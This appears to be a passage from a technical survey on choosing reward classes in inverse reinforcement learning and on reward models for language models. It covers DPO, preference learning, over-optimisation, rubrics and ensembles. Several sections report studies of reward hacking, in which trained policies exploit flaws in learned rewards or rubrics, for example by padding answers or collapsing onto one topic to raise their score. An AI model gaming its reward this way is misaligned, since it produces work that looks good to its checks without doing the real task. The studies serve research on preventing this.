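Suppose each demonstration is one dish, and a cook decides whether to add each of 15 ingredients to it. Thirteen of the choices are independent of all the others. The other two ingredients, salt and soy sauce, each go into half the dishes, but 72 per cent of dishes contain exactly one of them.

A reward with one weight per ingredient can't represent this link. Its best maximum-entropy model makes all 15 choices independent, so only half the dishes have exactly one seasoning. The KL divergence from the cook is 0.10, and more demonstrations can't reduce it. Adding a weight for each of the 105 pairs of ingredients gives a reward class with 120 weights, which can describe the cook exactly.

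For large n, the average estimation error is about d*/(2n). The effective dimension is 15 for the small class, even though that class is wrong, and 120 for the large one. The total errors are therefore 0.10 + 15/(2n) and 120/(2n):

| Demonstrations | 15 weights | 120 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.175 | 0.600 |
| 525 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| 2,000 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

Below about 525 dishes, the wrong class predicts the cook better than the correct one. In general, the choice changes at

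n = (extra weights)/(2 × approximation error).

If only 57 per cent of dishes contained exactly one seasoning, the approximation error would be about 0.01, and the larger class would outperform the smaller one after about 5,300 dishes. If an engineer suspected the right pair and added only that weight, the larger class would need about five dishes. If it had a separate reward for each of the 32,768 possible dishes, it would need around 160,000 demonstrations. These last two estimates are rough, because the formula assumes many more demonstrations than weights.

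The comparison also depends on how the learner will be used. If only the frequency of each ingredient matters, a model with 15 weights is enough, because it matches every average.

### Transfer and trained networks

These bounds apply to the environment where the expert acted. For example, the least-squares method measures its error against one chosen reward, over the states the expert visits. That reward could still fail when the switch in the two-state world jams.

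The theorems also don't cover most of what happens when people train a network. Chen and colleagues' data bound assumes that training has come within ε of the best policy. They prove that alternating small updates to the reward and the policy converges, but only for kernel rewards and only to a point where small changes no longer help. The September 2026 result requires a convex class, which rules out an ordinary network of fixed size. The least-squares analysis assumes that the learner finds the best sparse network, but doesn't address whether gradient descent would find it.

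Chen and colleagues compared neural-network and kernel rewards on Acrobot, Mountain Car and Hopper, with 500 demonstrations per task. Their network had hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units. For the kernel reward, they froze the first two layers at random values and trained only the 512 weights of the last. The formulas above, with 1,024 as the width, give the network a log covering number about 6,000 times larger than the kernel reward's. The network still scored slightly higher, but its training was slower and less stable. Five hundred demonstrations is far more than GAIL needed on these tasks, so estimation error may have been negligible for both rewards, and the test doesn't show which would do better with only four demonstrations.

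## 2022 to 2026: reward models for language models

Developers of language models make a reward model by taking a network already trained to predict a vast amount of text and training it further on human judgements, whereas a robot's reward network usually starts from random weights. Nobody has to design the features, but the pretrained network is flexible enough to fit chance patterns in the judgements.

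### A linear reward on learned features

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of one. As a decision problem, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action appends a token. Most reward models skip the intermediate states and give the finished response a single score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write this score as

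r(x, y) = u·h(x, y),

where x is the prompt, y the response, h the network's internal representation of both and u a list of weights. This is Abbeel and Ng's weighted sum with learned features. But training usually adjusts the network as well as u, so the reward class is much larger than the formula suggests.

The training data come from people who choose between two responses to the same prompt. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952, gives the probability that they prefer y₁ to y₂ as

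σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training adjusts the reward to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If people always prefer y₁, the gap between the scores, like the motorway weight in the maximum-entropy model, grows without limit unless something restrains it.

A reward of zero fits such comparisons poorly, as in Qiao and Beling's method, but the data still determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Scores of 1 and 3 predict the same choices as scores of 101 and 103, because the formula uses only the difference between them. When a whole response counts as one action, potential shaping reduces to adding this constant.

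The constant is harmless when a learner only compares responses to the same prompt. It matters if someone compares scores across prompts, for instance to find the questions a model answers worst.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the policy π directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward is β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)), where π₀ is the starting model and β is a constant. Razin and colleagues trained this implicit reward and an explicit reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same six language models. The explicit model ranked paraphrased or translated responses more accurately. The implicit reward did as well or better on two new subjects, mathematics and code.

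Their explanation is that the explicit reward generalises through the representation h. If training adjusts only u, a comparison between y₁ and y₂ changes the score of another response z in proportion to h(z)·(h(y₁) − h(y₂)), so the scores of responses with similar representations change similarly. The implicit reward depends more on the exact tokens, and raising it for one response can lower it for a paraphrase.

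### Rewards from demonstrations

A comparison shows which of two responses a person prefers, although both may be poor, while a demonstration shows what an expert wrote but not what it was better than. Fitting a reward to comparisons is therefore ordinary supervised learning rather than apprenticeship learning, though the designer faces the same choice of reward class. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) says comparisons are popular largely because they scale easily, and lists noise, cost and privacy among their drawbacks.

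The usual way to learn from demonstrations is *supervised fine-tuning*, which is behavioural cloning applied to text. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to it. Over the expert's tokens, they minimise the average of

λ(v(s) + log π(a | s) − γv(s′))² − log π(a | s).

With λ = 0 this is plain cloning. The expression in brackets is Cao and colleagues' formula for a reward that explains π, so the method penalises the squared size of the reward the policy implies. On models of up to 3 billion parameters, the method matched or slightly improved task performance and produced more varied text.

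Other methods follow GAIL and train a discriminator to tell the expert's text from the learner's. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) warns that when the demonstrations come from a model other than the learner, verb choice and formatting can dominate the learned reward, which then favors text that sounds like a particular author. To avoid this, the paper proposes fine-tuning the learner on the demonstrations first, then training the discriminator to tell the fine-tuned model's text from the original model's.

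*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* takes examples from both the learner and the expert. The learner's solutions count as positive examples if they reach the expert's answer, and expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors count as negative ones. The learned reward beat fine-tuning in seven of nine settings when the researchers chose the best version for each setting.

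Those versions differed in how often the reward scored the text. On school mathematics, one 7-billion-parameter model answered 85.8 per cent of questions correctly when trained with a single score at the end, 78.8 per cent with a score every 15 tokens and 38.4 per cent with a score for every token. Fine-tuning reached 70.1 per cent. A reward for every token gives more detailed feedback but is harder to optimise reliably.

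By October 2026 a reward learned from answers alone could replace an exact checker on some tasks. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, train a language model as a judge that estimates the probability that an answer came from the reference set. That probability is the learner's reward. The judge never sees the learner's reasoning. These are the shares of correct answers on new problems, or the average test reward in the second row:

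| Task | Fine-tuning | Exact checker as reward | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.9% |
| Writing an arithmetic expression in code | 44.9% | 85.8% | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Chemical formula from a molecule's structure | 94.5% | 67.9% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

The judges had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones learned better rewards. This seems to contradict the robot experiments, where smaller discriminators worked better with human demonstrations. But Bou and colleagues restrain the judge in other ways, by skipping its updates when it becomes too accurate and keeping its reward between 0 and 1. They also trained with the judge for longer than with the checker, so the small leads in the first two rows don't come from an equal comparison. In the third row, plain fine-tuning beat every learned reward.

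The judge has to keep learning. In another test the references were biomedical abstracts, and the learner's instructions didn't mention the subject. The researchers first used a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, and told it the subject. The learner's reward rose steadily, but 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. When the judge trained alongside the learner, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical and stayed varied. Finn and colleagues' almond-pouring robot had the same weakness, since its cost function worked well only while that function was still adapting.

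### Over-optimisation

A policy that keeps improving on a fixed learned reward can eventually get worse at the real task. This is called *over-optimisation*, or *reward hacking* when the policy exploits a particular flaw in the reward.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation by replacing the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models on 90 per cent of them. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

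They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n*, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The gold reward followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
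- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 responses. Choosing among more responses than that lowers the true gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

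Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted little better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data helped, unlike training on the same data four times.

Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then the true reward rises, on average, by half as much as the proxy. The true reward can fall only if the proxy has a different kind of error, such as a systematic mistake about responses unlike those in the training data.

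Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO. Correcting for response length didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

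σᵣ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σᵣ is the spread of true rewards, K the limit on the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the chance that a given response is relevant to a new prompt. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37 per cent. The formula also suggests letting K grow with the logarithm of M. A smaller K wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

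They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gain, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M and 57.1 per cent for M itself. The first two are too close to separate for that proxy, but the square root fits better for the larger ones.

The theory leaves the reward class unrestricted. It assumes that every response has an independent reward, so comparing some responses gives no information about others. The trained proxies did generalise to new prompts, yet their gains grew as slowly as the theory predicts, so the match is better evidence for the predicted curve than for the theory's explanation of it.

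### Restraining the policy or the reward

The most common restraint is a penalty on distance from the starting model. Maximising average reward minus β times the KL divergence gives

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response ends up with a probability of 73 per cent at β = 1 and over 99.99 per cent at β = 0.1. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not change these probabilities, because the constant cancels.

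This penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not correct errors in the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy was the same whatever the penalty's strength. The penalty raised only the proxy score at that distance, so its effect on the gold reward was like that of stopping training early. They caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

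A designer can act on the reward itself by training several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and trusting a score only when they agree. Suppose three models give one response 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, and another 6.0, 0.5 and 0.4. The second has the higher average, but ranking responses by their lowest score favours the first. Ensembles can't detect an error that all their members share, such as scoring long answers too highly. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles reduce over-optimisation, including a 2023 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues whose title includes the caveat that ensembles "do not eliminate reward hacking".

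A Bayesian output layer gives a similar warning with one network. If h is fixed and the prior on u is Gaussian, the reward is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel, and its uncertainty is largest in directions that the comparisons didn't cover. Suppose every comparison was between responses of equal length, and the weight on length has a prior standard deviation of 1. If a response is three units longer than a reference response, the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of at least 3, so a cautious learner avoids the longer response unless it is clearly better in other ways. An ordinary fit with weight decay would set the weight on length to zero and ignore the extra length.

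According to Aouad and colleagues, Banghua Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023 that for linear rewards, a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, if the comparisons cover enough cases. This pessimism should apply to the difference in reward between a response and a reference response to the same prompt, because no comparison can reduce the uncertainty about a constant added to the reward of every response to that prompt.

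These calculations assume that some weighted sum of the features describes people's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats reward hacking as a misspecification problem. If h doesn't encode whether a medical claim is true, the model can be confident about a false one, just as GPIRL couldn't recognise a police car without a feature for it.

A designer can also regularise h. One way is to keep training the network to predict text while it learns the comparisons, so that its features stay general. Another is to limit the information in h, which resembles Peng and colleagues' limit on discriminators. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists this kind of information-theoretic reward model, along with ensembles, among the common defences.

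### Rubrics and named features

Hand-chosen features have returned as *rubrics*. A rubric lists criteria for judging answers to a prompt, such as "advises the user to consult a doctor". A language model checks each criterion, so the engineer can describe a feature in a sentence instead of writing a formula for it. The reward is typically a weighted sum of the results.

Policies also exploit rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which the model that checked the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. The trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher on completeness, but 2.91 lower on conciseness and 0.85 lower on factual correctness.

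About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should contain, so adding material was the easiest way to raise the score. This is a missing-feature problem like those of 2004 to 2010. Readable criteria make such an omission easier to find, but people still have to check for it.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random part of each rubric at every training step, with 30 to 50 per cent working best. In its experiments on medical and scientific questions, the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's scores rose together and then diverged. When the reward is an unnormalised weighted sum, dropping each criterion independently with the same probability only scales down the average reward, so the same answer still scores highest on average. Any benefit presumably comes from the noise, which makes it harder for the policy to settle on one exploit. *Reinforcement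 Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) changes the reward more directly, by using exact checks where possible and showing the judge only the context it needs for each criterion.

Designed features can also be combined with demonstrations. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes each response with eight numbers, including its length, its topics and another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The discriminator is a weighted sum of these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, with 44 weights and a constant. GPT-5.1 wrote the "expert" answers, with separate sets for adults and children.

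When the researchers fitted this reward once and then froze it, it gave positive weight to length. The average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, and the discriminator rated the learner's answers as more expert than the expert's own. They could see the cause by reading the weights. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained policy to the original model, leaving out ties. Each policy started from a fine-tuned model:

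| Features | Frozen reward | Reward refitted during training |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Eight, with length | 58.1% | 85.8% |

Removing one feature helped almost as much as refitting the reward throughout training. This required knowing which feature to remove, which is easy when there are eight features but hard with the thousands in h.

Fine-tuning alone scored 79.0 per cent with 4,000 demonstrations, so the learned reward added useful information. With 500 demonstrations, fine-tuning alone scored 57.9 per cent, and adding the reward raised this to 65.5 per cent. But on a second model, maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores achieved 75.9 per cent, compared with 61.8 per cent for the learned reward.

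None of this establishes that named features generalise better than learned ones, because Wiliński and colleagues didn't train an unrestricted reward network on the same demonstrations, and a single language model judged all the answers. The clearer benefit of named features is that people can inspect the reward. *IR³* (2026) applies this idea to already trained models. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct a model's objective, then looks for features in it that correspond to hacking.

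### Is a reward simpler than a policy?

Given a set of comparisons, one can fit a reward model and then train a policy on it, or fit the policy directly with DPO. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that the first method should have no advantage, because the policy's own samples contain no new human judgements and passing the data through a reward model can only lose information. They prove that both methods produce the same policy if the reward class and the policy class can express the same preferences and training finds the optimum.

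In practice the longer route works better. Swamy and colleagues compared the two routes on summarising text, using the same data, starting model and optimiser. For the longer route, they drew 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. Its win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of data.

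They argue that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. The classes of reward functions and policies may be equally large, but neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions. Training therefore finds a fairly simple reward, and policy optimisation then considers only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. This restriction is implicit in the way networks learn. The explanation revives Ng and Russell's original case for inferring rewards.

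The researchers tried to rule out other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the second step barely helped, so extra samples alone don't seem to account for the gap. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that the reward is simpler than the policy.

They also predicted that the advantage would vanish if the reward were no simpler than the policy. In one test, the summaries were only two words long, so there was little to plan. In the other, the true reward was each summary's overlap with a particular human-written one, which a reward model could learn fully only by storing that human-written summary. The longer route gained about one percentage point in the first test and nothing in the second.

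*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on misspecification. If the policy class can't represent the ideal policy, fitting a reward first still finds the best policy in the class, while DPO may not. On this explanation, the sizes of the reward and policy classes matter less than which class is misspecified.

Razin and colleagues trace the weakness of DPO's implicit reward to its reliance on exact tokens. That could also explain why the gap vanished in the overlap test, where the reward measures exact words.

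Razin and colleagues tested the rewards on a task that helps to separate the two explanations, finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Valid routes are easy to check but hard to produce, and they depend on exact tokens. Swamy and colleagues' account seems to predict that the implicit reward would be harder to learn here than the explicit one. But the implicit reward identified the valid route in 99.3 per cent of new pairs, against 98.0 per cent for the explicit reward, although the same model couldn't produce a single valid route. This counts against the simplicity argument as an account of reward accuracy. Razin and colleagues didn't train a policy on either reward, so the test doesn't show whether learning a reward first would have produced better routes.
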